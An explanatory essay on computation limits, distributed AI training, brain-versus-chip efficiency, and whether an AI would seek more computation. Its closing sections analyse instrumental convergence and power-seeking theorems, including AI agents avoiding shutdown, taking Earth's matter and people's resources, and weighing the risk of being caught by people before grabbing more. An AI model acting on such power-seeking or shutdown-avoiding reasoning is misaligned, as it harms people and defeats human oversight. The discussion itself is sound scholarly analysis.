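
A computer can try every possible key to a cipher despite almost any delay between its processors, because each processor checks its own share of the keys and only has to send a message if it finds the right one. In a swarm of processors around the Sun, that message would take at most 17 minutes to arrive.

Following a chain of records through a database tolerates almost no delay, because each record contains the address of the next. Extra processors wouldn't help, since the computer must read one record before it can look up another. If the records were scattered at random through an Earth-sized memory, following a million of them would take at least six hours. In a memory with a radius of 15 centimetres, light could make the same number of trips in half a millisecond.

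Most large jobs include some work that can run in parallel and some that has to run in sequence. If 1% of a job has to run in sequence, no number of processors can finish it more than 100 times as fast as a single processor, even with no communication delay.

### Training AI across distant data centres

Training a large AI model is a mixed job of this kind. In the standard method for training across several sites, each site has a copy of the model and processes part of a batch of data. The sites then combine their proposed adjustments to the model's parameters (the numbers that training changes) before any of them starts the next batch.

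Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each batch takes about five seconds to process, and a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so L/t is 0.005. Sending the adjustments for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes about 200 milliseconds, even over links with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The links' capacity is therefore the main constraint. By Epoch AI's estimate, the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

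Companies already train this way on a smaller scale. In 2025, Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Nvidia reports 96% scaling efficiency for its software across separated sites, meaning added chips contribute nearly their full share of speed.

Other methods need far less communication. In DiLoCo, developed at Google DeepMind, each site trains alone for many steps and then shares the total change in its model. In a newer version, the sites keep working while a central program combines whatever updates have arrived, so no site has to wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of two to five gigabits per second, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization.

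*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) also examines hardware failures, which can limit an integrated machine before latency does. If each chip fails once a year on average, a machine with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations of that size, a conventional system that could drop broken sections and keep running used 58% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 88% for a system split into eight independent groups. With twice as many chips, the figures fell to 40% and 80%.

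Updates can be imprecise as well as infrequent. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites exchanging updates with a hub. Sending five bits per value instead of 16 tripled the number of updates a 1,000-kilometre link could carry and made the result only about 0.4% worse. However, the model had only 22,000 parameters, and the precision a large language model needs late in training is still unknown.

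With five-second training steps, a signal through fibre reaches the opposite side of the world in 2% of a step, so the Earth is small enough, in terms of latency, to work as a single machine for training. A swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun is too large, because its sites would take about 200 steps while a message crossed it. In Google's experiments, sites exchanged each part of the model every 24 steps.

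Work within a site tolerates less delay than work split between sites, because chips that share a multiplication have to exchange results many times per training step. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get enough power, partly because future training methods might need more communication.

### Wires and pipes

As a machine grows, its connections take up a larger share of its volume. Suppose each processor is wired to a fixed number of others at random places in the machine. The average wire gets longer in proportion to the machine's radius R, so the total volume of wire grows as the number of processors times R. The machine's volume grows as R³. Once wires fill most of the space, the number of processors can therefore grow only as R², so doubling the radius makes room for four times as many processors instead of eight.

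The number of wires per processor may have to grow too. Shainline calculates that for a message to cross a random network in an average of two hops, each node needs about 400 connections in a network of 100,000 nodes and more than 1,000 in a network of a million.

Keeping most connections short saves a lot of space. *Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout* (Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues, 2002) found that the areas of the mammalian cortex seem to be in positions that keep wiring short, at a "best-in-a-billion" level.

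Wiring would fill most of a planet-sized computer, even if most links were short. Sandberg's *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999) describes a computer 18,000 kilometres across in which only 1% of links are long. Its processors and memory occupy an outer layer 1.35 kilometres deep, and optical links fill nearly all the rest. The design uses reversible logic to limit heat. Hardware with a brain's power density would have to be much smaller, because cooling at 300 K limits it to three centimetres.

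Cooling pipes also make signal paths longer. In Sandberg's one-kilometre ball of quantum-dot logic running at full speed, pipes leave about 0.5% of the volume for computing. The ball is therefore nearly six times as wide as a solid ball of the same processors would be, and signals take that much longer to cross it. Wiring, which his model leaves out, would make the ball even wider.

### One mind or many?

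Some people argue that signal delay makes planet-sized minds pointless. Electronics can work millions of times faster than neurons. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a signal through the Earth would seem to take 12 hours, and one across the swarm around the Sun would seem to take 32 years.

*Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* estimates how many fast minds could live close enough together to talk with delays that feel to them like about a second at most. At 100,000 times human speed, the community could have 2.8 billion members. Each further tenfold increase in speed divides that number by 100, so at 100 million times human speed it could have only 2,800. On this view, a small, fast computer is better than a planet-sized one for most thinking.

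Michael Timothy Bennett makes a related argument about consciousness. He assumes that everything in a conscious moment must be physically present at one instant, and that its parts must exchange signals in both directions within a short window of time. A mind's diameter can then be at most the signal speed times the length of the window if its parts communicate through a hub, or half that if every pair communicates directly. He argues that anything larger would be a group rather than a single mind.

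His two assumptions are open to dispute, and the limit is less strict than it sounds. With a window of 100 milliseconds, within the range supported by experiments on human perception, signals at the speed of light would allow a diameter of 30,000 kilometres with a hub or 15,000 without one. Both exceed the Earth's diameter. The limit therefore rules out a fast planet-sized mind but not one that works at a human pace. It also doesn't restrict how much a committee can compute.

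The usual reply to the argument from delay is that a large machine can be a hierarchy. Sandberg suggests dividing it into units that are synchronized internally but communicate with each other more slowly, much as computers on the web do. The outside world might seem frozen to individual members of a fast civilisation but move at a convenient speed for the civilisation as a whole.

Shainline imagines an Earth-sized network of this kind, in which each region the size of a data centre combines its information every microsecond, and thousands of regions combine theirs several times per second. Machines spread across the asteroid belt would be too far apart to do this and would form "a community of cognitive entities". He doesn't expect cooling to be a fundamental obstacle, but his superconducting hardware gives off ten watts per square metre and needs about a thousand times that much power for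 refrigeration. A layer of it covering the Earth would produce over 20 times as much heat as a surface at 300 K can radiate.

The units in a hierarchy could also diverge. In Reddy's simulation, random transmission errors gave each site a slightly different copy of the model, and the resulting penalty was 0.8% after 40 rounds of training and 28.6% after 640. Sending every site an exact copy every ten rounds kept the penalty to about 1%. Real units would also learn different things from different surroundings, so they would need regular contact to remain a single mind in any useful sense.

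The hierarchy argument seems stronger if the question is what the machine can do. A planet-sized machine can include a small, fast computer for urgent or sequential work, and the extra matter does no harm unless it takes power or cooling from that computer. The distant parts can still store data, test ideas and work on problems that take longer than the signal delay. The machine's output depends much less on whether we call it one mind.

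### Is there a maximum useful size?

How large a computer can be and still work as one machine depends on what its parts have to finish before they next exchange signals. The table assumes that signals travel at the speed of light and have to cross the machine only once.

| Task | Time available | Largest diameter |
|---|---|---|
| One step of a 3 GHz processor | 0.33 nanoseconds | 10 cm |
| One cycle of Shainline's network at 1 MHz | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
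| One firing of a fast neuron | 10 milliseconds | 3,000 km |
| One cycle of a brain rhythm at 6 Hz | 170 milliseconds | 50,000 km |
| One training step in Epoch AI's plan | 5 seconds | 1.5 million km |
| One share of a key search | No deadline | No limit |

For a job that divides evenly among processors, there is also a size that finishes it soonest. Suppose the machine has to perform W operations and then send signals across its full width before it can continue. With N processors, each performing s operations per second, one round takes

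W/(Ns) + 2R/c.

Adding processors shortens the computing time but lengthens the signal time, because the ball's radius grows as the cube root of the number of processors. The total time is lowest when computing takes a third as long as the signal. An Earth-sized ball is therefore fastest if each processor has about 14 milliseconds of work between exchanges. With less work than that, a smaller ball would finish sooner.

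The best width for a machine grows slowly with the amount of work between exchanges. With 10,000 times as much work, the fastest machine has 1,000 times as many processors and is ten times as wide. Bradbury similarly thought, without using algebra, that the best architecture would depend on the size of the problem. He called Jupiter brains obsolete but accepted that they might be the fastest design for a limited set of problems.

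This calculation leaves out the cost of matter and power. A machine with half as many processors as the fastest one would take only about 10% longer, so an agent that had to pay for its hardware would build a machine well below the fastest size.

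## Would human bodies be useful to a machine as batteries or processors?

A machine seeking more computation could gain from people in three ways. Living people might do something useful for it, such as producing power or thinking. Their atoms might make good hardware. Or it might use the land, energy and cooling capacity that people now use, but not their bodies. These possibilities are easy to confuse, but the quantities involved are very different.

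### Bodies as batteries

In the 1999 film *The Matrix*, machines keep people unconscious in pods and use their bodies as a power supply. A human body at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, according to the engineer Amin Al-Habaibeh, and the output can exceed 1,000 watts during exercise. That energy comes from food. As Syfy explains in an article on the film, under the first law of thermodynamics a body can convert energy but not create it, so the machines can't get more energy out than they put in as food.

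A machine could turn little of a person's body heat into work, because a body is only slightly warmer than its surroundings. A perfect engine running between a body at 310 K and a room at 293 K would convert 5.5% of the heat, or 5.5 of the roughly 100 watts a person gives off. Burning the food in a generator would yield more work than even having people pedal. *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* puts the best generators at 60% to 80% efficiency and the human body at about 25%, which is roughly what muscles achieve when they turn food into movement.

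Solar panels would produce even more energy from the same land. A productive maize field yields about half a watt of food energy per square metre, averaged over the year, so feeding one person takes about 200 square metres. In a fairly sunny place, a 20% efficient panel averages about 40 watts per square metre.

| Use of 200 square metres of land | Average power |
|---|---|
| Grow maize, feed one person, run a perfect engine on the body heat | 5.5 watts |
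| Grow maize and burn it in a generator of 60% efficiency | 60 watts |
| Cover the land with solar panels | 8,000 watts |

The world's 8.2 billion people together give off about 0.8 trillion watts of heat, and Earth absorbs about 150,000 times as much power from sunlight. According to a calculation on Dedoimedo, a personal technology site, breeding farms with ten billion people would produce only a trillion watts of low-grade heat.

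In the film, the sky is dark and the machines feed the dead to the living. A 70-kilogram adult contains roughly 14 kilograms of fat and 11 of protein. Burning these would release about 800 million joules, the amount of heat a living body gives off in three months. Over a 70-year life, a person gives off more than 250 times that much, so the dead could supply less than half a per cent of the food the living need. Burning everyone now alive would release about 5 × 10^18 joules, which Earth absorbs from the Sun in about 40 seconds. The film's machines also have fusion power, so human batteries would be pointless.

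### How much can a brain compute?

A popular repair to the plot has the machines use people's brains as processors instead. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, looked for the number of FLOPs per second that would let a computer perform the brain's tasks equally well, given the right software. The estimate he finds most persuasive models the brain's signals directly:

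1. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other.
2. Neurons fire between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second.
3. Modelling the effect of each signal might take 1 to 100 FLOPs.

The product is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. Physics supports a cap of about that size, because at body temperature the brain's 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. Another method scales up from a piece of nervous tissue that people already understand. Bostrom's lower figure, 10^14 operations per second, comes from the retina's contrast enhancement.

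None of these figures counts the brain's own operations, because neurons don't perform FLOPs. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that measuring a nervous system's speed in FLOPS could be a mistake. The scientific evidence is also limited. Researchers have had a wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

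Some published totals for the brain are much higher. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) uses 10^18 operations per second on 25 watts. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, calculate 6.24 × 10^18 FLOPS and an efficiency of 79% relative to the Landauer limit. They simulated networks of up to 15,600 neurons arranged in spheres, found that the activity settles into long repeating patterns, and extrapolated to 86 billion neurons by counting the patterns such networks could hold. Their model also gives the brain a memory of 7.5 billion gigabytes. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, multiplies the number of synapses by 4.7 bits and gets 59 to 590 terabytes, at least ten thousand times less. Nobody has shown that a brain can reliably write and read all the patterns in Ma and Guo's model, so their figures deserve little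 weight.

### Brains against 2026 chips

Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip that reached full production in 2026, performs 4 × 10^15 16-bit FLOPs per second. Nvidia fits 40,000 of these chips into a 100-megawatt site, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site. (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts the chip alone at about 1.8 kilowatts.) At 2.5 kilowatts, each chip performs 1.6 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule.

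| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Operations per joule | Compared with Rubin at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.3 times |
| Olin-Ammentorp, signals across synapses | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 | 2 to 20 times |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 30 times |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 3,000 times |
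| *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* | 10^18 | 4 × 10^16 | 25,000 times |
| Ma and Guo | 6 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 | 200,000 times |

So the brain is either three times less efficient than the chip or 200,000 times more efficient, depending on what counts as an operation. The comparison also depends on the number format. If a synapse stores 4.7 bits, it is fairer to compare it with the chip's 4-bit arithmetic, which runs at 35 × 10^15 operations per second. That is 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule, in the middle of Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain.

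Comparing brains and chips by energy per word avoids having to define an operation. People speak about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp found that language models on Nvidia's H100 and newer chips use less energy. However, while a brain is efficient with one task at a time, the chips achieve this only by serving many users at once, so that each read of the model's parameters from memory is used for all of them.

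The brain's advantage is clearest in memory. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so matching Olin-Ammentorp's estimate for one brain would take 200 to 2,000 chips drawing between 0.5 and 5 megawatts. Those chips would have far more arithmetic capacity than a single brain needs. Brains also use little energy to learn. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of a person's life use about as much energy as training a ten-billion-parameter model from scratch. But each new brain has to spend those years learning, while an AI company can copy a trained model in minutes.

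Speed and communication limit the use of people as processors more than energy does. Neurons are about a million times slower than transistors, which rules them out for work that has to run in sequence. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person's senses gather about a billion bits per second, but their behaviour conveys only about ten. At that rate, all of humanity puts out roughly 10 gigabytes per second, while a single Rubin chip can exchange 3,000 gigabytes per second with its neighbours.

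The two rates measure different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the ten bits count only choices that change the outcome of a task. In typing, that includes which key is pressed but not how hard. Electrodes in the brain could extract far more raw data than fingers can type, but the brain might not make useful choices any faster.

The brain uses only 20 watts, but keeping it running requires a body that uses 100 watts, sleeps for a third of the day, and needs air, sanitation and medical care. The 200 square metres of land that grow enough maize to feed one person could instead hold enough solar panels to run three Rubin chips. Together, the chips would perform about 12 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOPs per second for the brain, though they would still be slower than the brain if its true figure is 10^17.

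Human brains still provide most of the world's computing power. At 10^15 FLOPs per second each, they add up to 8 × 10^24, about 400 times the total for the world's AI chips in May 2026. An AI would therefore have good reason to want people working for it, though hiring them would be easier than wiring their brains into a machine. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year, it would match human brains in about five and a half years. A machine running at the Landauer limit on all the sunlight Earth absorbs would have about 20 billion times the computing power of all human brains, so keeping people as processors would gain it almost nothing.

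### Is brain tissue already close to the limit?

*Thoughts On Computronium* suggests that brain matter may be a strong candidate for computronium, so a friendly superintelligence might fill the universe with happy people instead of taking them apart. The argument uses Ray Kurzweil's estimate that a brain performs 20 × 10^15 operations per second, which made the brain look a million times as efficient as the best supercomputer of 2020. But Kurzweil assumed that every neuron fires 200 times per second. With Olin-Ammentorp's average of 0.7 times per second, the estimate falls to 7 × 10^13, and the brain is only about twice as efficient as a Rubin chip.

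Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) makes a much better case from physics. Sending signals along wires takes a large part of the energy used in both brains and chips. Cannell argues that a reliable signal needs up to one electronvolt for every nanometre or so of wire, which comes to about one watt for all the wiring in a brain. He models a synapse as an analog multiplier, which needs about 100,000 charged particles to reach 8-bit precision, and this adds between 0.1 and 1 watt. The brain's consumption is then within about a factor of ten of the minimum. On this view, it makes sense for the brain to be slow, because at the speed of a chip it would use about ten megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the Sun.

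*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply, argues that Cannell's minimums come from engineering practice, not thermodynamics. A machine can recover most of the energy that represents a bit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Multiplication also doesn't have to be analog. The minimum energy released by multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's model.

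In the discussion that followed, Cannell agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation", meaning machines that discard their signal energy, as brains and today's chips do. He doubted that reversible computers would be practical soon. That is reasonable for the next decade of AI hardware, his main subject, but it has little bearing on a machine able to take a planet apart, which could presumably also build superconducting wires.

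Measurements also show that neurons use far more energy per bit than the Landauer limit. According to *Cytoskeletal Signaling*, sending one bit across a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, and coding a bit in spikes uses one million to ten million. Each molecule releases about 20 kT, so the synapse uses roughly 300,000 times the limit and the spikes use 30 million to 300 million times the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert attributes this to the complicated machinery that a neuron needs to send a single bit along its length. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Jess Riedel says he thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit.

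Evolution had to work with cells that grow, repair themselves, run on sugar and send signals at no more than 100 metres per second. Bostrom expects that much of the brain's circuitry is redundant because its parts are noisy and unreliable, so more reliable hardware could do the same work with less circuitry. Even if Cannell is right about tissue, a machine could grow neurons without using human bodies.

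### Neurons in a dish

A few laboratories already grow neurons for computing. In work published in 2022, researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs connected about 800,000 neurons to a computer, and the culture learned to move a paddle in the video game Pong. The company released its first commercial product, the CL1, in 2025. It costs $35,000, and by early 2026 it could run the shooting game Doom, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026).

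In August 2026, a rack of 20 CL1 units started work at the National University of Singapore. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports that each unit has about 200,000 human neurons and keeps them alive for six months. It also reports that a site in Melbourne runs 120 more units. At 200,000 neurons per unit, the Singapore rack would hold about 4 million, but IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million. The higher total would be consistent with 800,000 neurons per unit, as in the Pong experiment.

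Cortical Labs' CL1, a computer that uses living neurons, is still a research instrument. The company advertises low energy use, but Nexithon Technologies found no published benchmark to support this, and nobody involved claims that the neurons compute faster than transistors. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, quotes the company's figure of about 25 watts per unit. A human brain uses less than that for 86 billion neurons. At 200,000 neurons per unit, matching that number would take nearly 11 megawatts and cost $15 billion. However, most of the 25 watts presumably goes on electronics and life support, which larger cultures could share, so the comparison is a poor measure of the neurons' own energy use.

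### Atoms, land and heat

All living people have a combined mass of about 4 × 10^11 kilograms, allowing for children. That is 7 × 10^-14 of Earth's mass, or roughly one part in ten trillion. If computing output grew in proportion to mass, adding everyone's atoms to a planet-sized machine would gain it about 37 minutes of computing every billion years. Bodies aren't a rich source of scarce materials either. They are about 18% carbon, but the crust contains more than a hundred million times as much carbon as all of humanity.

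The atoms in human bodies alone therefore give an AI very little reason to take people apart. Even a slight preference for keeping people, or a little effort needed to collect them, would outweigh it. But an AI converting the whole crust wouldn't need a special reason to include the people on it.

*Its Favorite Things*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. The figures for batteries and processors support this, at least for a machine with mature technology. People would then have no usefulness to protect them, and the resources they use would matter far more to the machine than the material in their bodies.

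Humans use far more energy than their bodies do. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy (2019) traces this to the controlled use of fire, about half a million years ago. The world now uses about 2,400 watts per person, almost exactly enough to run one Rubin chip. Farming occupies about a third of Earth's land, and solar panels on that area could supply roughly 2 × 10^15 watts, a hundred times present energy use.

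Keeping the planet cool enough for people would restrict a machine even more. Staying below Balbi and Lingam's 6 K threshold limits waste heat to about 10^16 watts, roughly an eleventh of what a bare planet at 300 K could radiate beyond absorbed sunlight. If a machine with plenty of fusion power stayed on Earth and kept it habitable, it would therefore give up more than nine-tenths of the computation it could otherwise run at that temperature. Leaving people's atoms alone would mean giving up one part in ten trillion.

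## Would more computation help with almost any goal?

The argument that an AI has reason to convert the Earth into computers depends on how much it would gain from more computing, since human bodies would be of little use to it. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their purpose. He called these tendencies "basic drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea but avoided the word "drive", because people can pursue a goal, such as filing a tax return, without feeling a drive to do so.

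His version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For computation, the argument has five steps.

1. More computation lets an agent predict more accurately, search through more plans and test more designs.
2. Better predictions, plans and designs make most final goals easier to achieve.
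3. A capable agent recognises this, so it has a reason to get more computation.
4. Computers consist of matter and run on energy, so the agent also has a reason to get those.
5. If nothing outweighs this reason, the agent takes matter and energy wherever it can, including from people.

Bostrom accepts many exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to think much, and extra thinking takes time, storage and effort. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. But Bostrom expects better thinking to be very valuable to an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

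### Goals that use computation and goals that consist of it

AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an AI tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites his suggestion that the AI might rationally turn the planet, and everyone on it, into computers. The AI would need computation only as a means to a proof, and once it had found and checked one, more computers would add very little.

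Some goals consist of computing. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and an AI that wants to run as many simulated lives as possible would be similar. Such an agent would want more computation even if it didn't improve its plans. It may also want matter for storage. At a thousand atoms per bit, Earth's mass could store about 4 × 10^46 digits of pi.

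Other goals need hardly any computation. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a superintelligent agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Improving its mind or hoarding resources would delay the milk, so it would be irrational to do either.

### A small choice problem

Suppose an agent can keep its small computer, which lets it achieve only outcome A, or take a larger one, which lets it achieve either A or B. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals might treat the value the agent places on each outcome as a random number between 0 and 1. With the small computer, the agent gets an average value of 1/2. With the larger one, it can choose the outcome it prefers, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

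Turner and colleagues use the same two averages to compare a situation where an agent has one option with a situation where it has two. They define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, so the larger computer gives the agent more power.

However, each agent has its own goals, not an average of all possible ones. Half of all agents prefer A and gain nothing from the larger computer. If taking it means losing value c, on the same scale from 0 to 1, an agent should take it only if it values B at least c more than A. The share of agents that do is (1 − c)²/2.

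| Cost of the larger computer | Share of agents that gain by taking it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (the rest are indifferent) |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 12% |

In this example, more computation never hurts if agents give up nothing to get it, but most agents are better off without it if it requires even a moderate sacrifice.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues proved a more general result about agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. They took any assignment of rewards to states and considered every way of rearranging those rewards among the states. Suppose one move gives the agent the same options as another, apart from the names of the states, plus some extra ones. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many of the rearrangements favour the move with more options as favour the other.

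Shutdown usually leaves an agent in a single state forever, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. The theorems don't mention computers, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. The proofs also assume that the agent behaves optimally and can observe the whole state of its environment, which is rarely true of real systems.

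Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes fewer assumptions about rewards. His agents choose between sets of lotteries, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome. They maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He assumes that an observer knows nothing about an agent's goals except that it prefers some outcomes to others.

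Tarsney proves that if one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set. He gives money, energy and computation as examples of all-purpose resources that might extend an agent's options in this way. For instance, a larger computer might raise an agent's chance of success at anything it tried from 60% to 70%. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would then benefit. He concedes that this is an idealisation, because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others.

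When they do, the question of which choice gives more power may have no answer. Tarsney proves that no measure can both rank every pair of situations by power and predict what random agents will tend to choose. To apply his proof to ten outcomes, suppose that one machine lets an agent rule out any one outcome, and another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%. Either way, the other nine are equally likely.

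An agent that only wants to avoid one particular outcome should choose the first machine, which is certain to avoid it, over the second, which has a 92% chance of doing so. But an agent that will accept only one particular outcome should choose the second machine, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome, compared with 11% for the first. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is choosing can't predict the choice.

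### A bias is not a guarantee

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion, partly because he counts outcomes differently. The choice problem above treats A as the same outcome whichever computer the agent uses. In Gallow's main analysis, an agent may care how it achieves something, so getting A with the small computer and getting A with the large one are separate outcomes with unrelated values. Two of the three outcomes then require the large computer, so two-thirds of random agents would take it, but a third would refuse it even if it were free.

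Gallow finds that agents with random desires are biased towards keeping more choices open, towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many situations, towards preserving their present desires. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving their own thinking. An agent that improves its thinking may even find its future harder to predict, because it can't foresee what it will decide afterwards. He also proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts in a one-off decision.

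In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow explains that a bias toward a choice means only that its probability is above 1/N, where N is the number of choices. With a thousand choices, a choice with a 0.2% chance is twice as likely as average but still very unlikely. He makes the same point in the paper with the example of people picking a number between one and a billion. They are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will pick either.

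Tarsney's approach seems to better describe AI agents whose developers give them goals about results. An agent designing a drug will usually have no preference about which computer runs its simulations. But developers also train agents to avoid certain methods, and Gallow's approach allows for such preferences. Tarsney replies that an observer who knows nothing about an agent should consider it no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. This is reasonable for random agents, but developers don't train agents at random.

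There is also a dispute about what it means to help a goal. According to *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and it is doubtful that existing accounts can support the argument's more alarming conclusions.

### How much does extra computation add?

Even when more computation always helps, it may help very little. When a machine looks for a cipher key by trying every possibility, each extra bit in the key doubles the work. With 10^20 times as much computation, it can search keys only about 66 bits longer (log2(10^20) ≈ 66). Adding nine random bytes to the key would cancel the entire gain.

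Other tasks gain more.

| Task | How the result grows with computation | Gain from 10^20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every cipher key | Logarithm | 66 more bits |
| Searching every line of play in chess | Logarithm | About 13 more half-moves |
| Modelling weather on a grid | Fourth root | Grid spacing 100,000 times finer |
| Estimating an average from random samples | Square root | 10 more decimal places |
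| Running simulated minds | In proportion | 10^20 times as many minds |

The chess figure assumes about 35 legal moves in each position. The weather figure assumes that halving the grid spacing takes 16 times as much computation, because the model needs twice as many points in each of three dimensions and twice as many time steps. A finer grid also needs better starting measurements, which more computers can't supply.

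Comparing more plans also has diminishing returns. If plans have random values between 0 and 1, the best of n plans averages n/(n + 1). That is 0.91 for ten plans, 0.99 for a hundred and 0.999 for a thousand, so an agent that has compared a hundred plans can gain only about 1% more on average, however long it searches. This result depends heavily on how the values vary. If one plan in a billion were a million times better than the rest, a much longer search could still be worthwhile.

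The computer scientist Toby Walsh has used similar points to argue that explosive growth in machine intelligence is far from inevitable. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) summarise his argument that a physical upper bound on intelligence, or the difficulty of the problems themselves, might prevent a machine from becoming much smarter than people. They consider his arguments far from conclusive.

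A small gain can still matter if it is enough to solve a problem. If testing a key takes a thousand FLOPs, the world's AI chips in May 2026 could try every 89-bit key in about a year. A machine running at the Landauer limit on the sunlight Earth absorbs would have about eight trillion times their capacity, so it could search keys 43 bits longer in the same time. It could try every 128-bit key in less than a month, but trying every 256-bit key would take about 10^37 years. The machine would therefore be very useful to an agent that needed to break a 128-bit key, but an agent that needed to break a 256-bit key would have to find a weakness in the cipher instead.

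An agent that values simulated minds in proportion to their number would never see diminishing returns from more computation. If each mind takes 10^15 FLOPs per second, the AI chips of May 2026 could run 20 million minds, and the sunlight machine could run about 1.6 × 10^20. This agent would value the planet trillions of times more than all those chips. An agent choosing among a hundred good plans might gain almost nothing from the extra computation.

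### Goals that can be satisfied

A goal that seems limited doesn't necessarily limit the resources an agent would use. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check would add less expected utility than the one before, but the agent would continue if nothing else had a higher expected utility.

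Risk changes this conclusion. Suppose the agent is already 99% sure of success and that taking more resources would raise this to 99.9%. It should take them only if the chance that people catch it and destroy the paperclips is below about 0.9%. An agent already 99.9999% sure should accept a risk of no more than one in a million. So an agent that is almost sure of success has good reason to avoid conflict, at least until it can take more with almost no danger.

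The agent that values simulated minds in proportion to their number would take much greater risks. If it could multiply the number of minds by eight trillion, and failure would leave it with none, trying would have the higher expected utility even with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. Few people would gamble like that for any goal. The theorems don't address whether training could produce an AI that would.

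### Cost and delay

A larger computer takes time to build. If a job takes a year on an agent's present computer, a replacement, however fast, can finish it sooner only if it is ready within that year. It may therefore be better to start urgent jobs at once. Building first makes more sense for long projects and for goals with no end, such as calculating digits of pi.

An agent may also be impatient. If it values each year's results 5% less than the previous year's, it gives results a century away only 0.6% of the weight of present ones, so it has little reason to start a project that takes that long to produce them. But Bostrom points out that discounting doesn't necessarily stop an expansion already under way, because it reduces the present weight of what each future step will require as well as what it will bring.

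The agent may also have ways to get results that use fewer resources. Bostrom notes that a better algorithm can make a program run faster on the same hardware. For a task on a billion items, replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log2 n makes the task about 30 million times faster. But better software also makes extra hardware more productive, so it doesn't always reduce the demand for computers.

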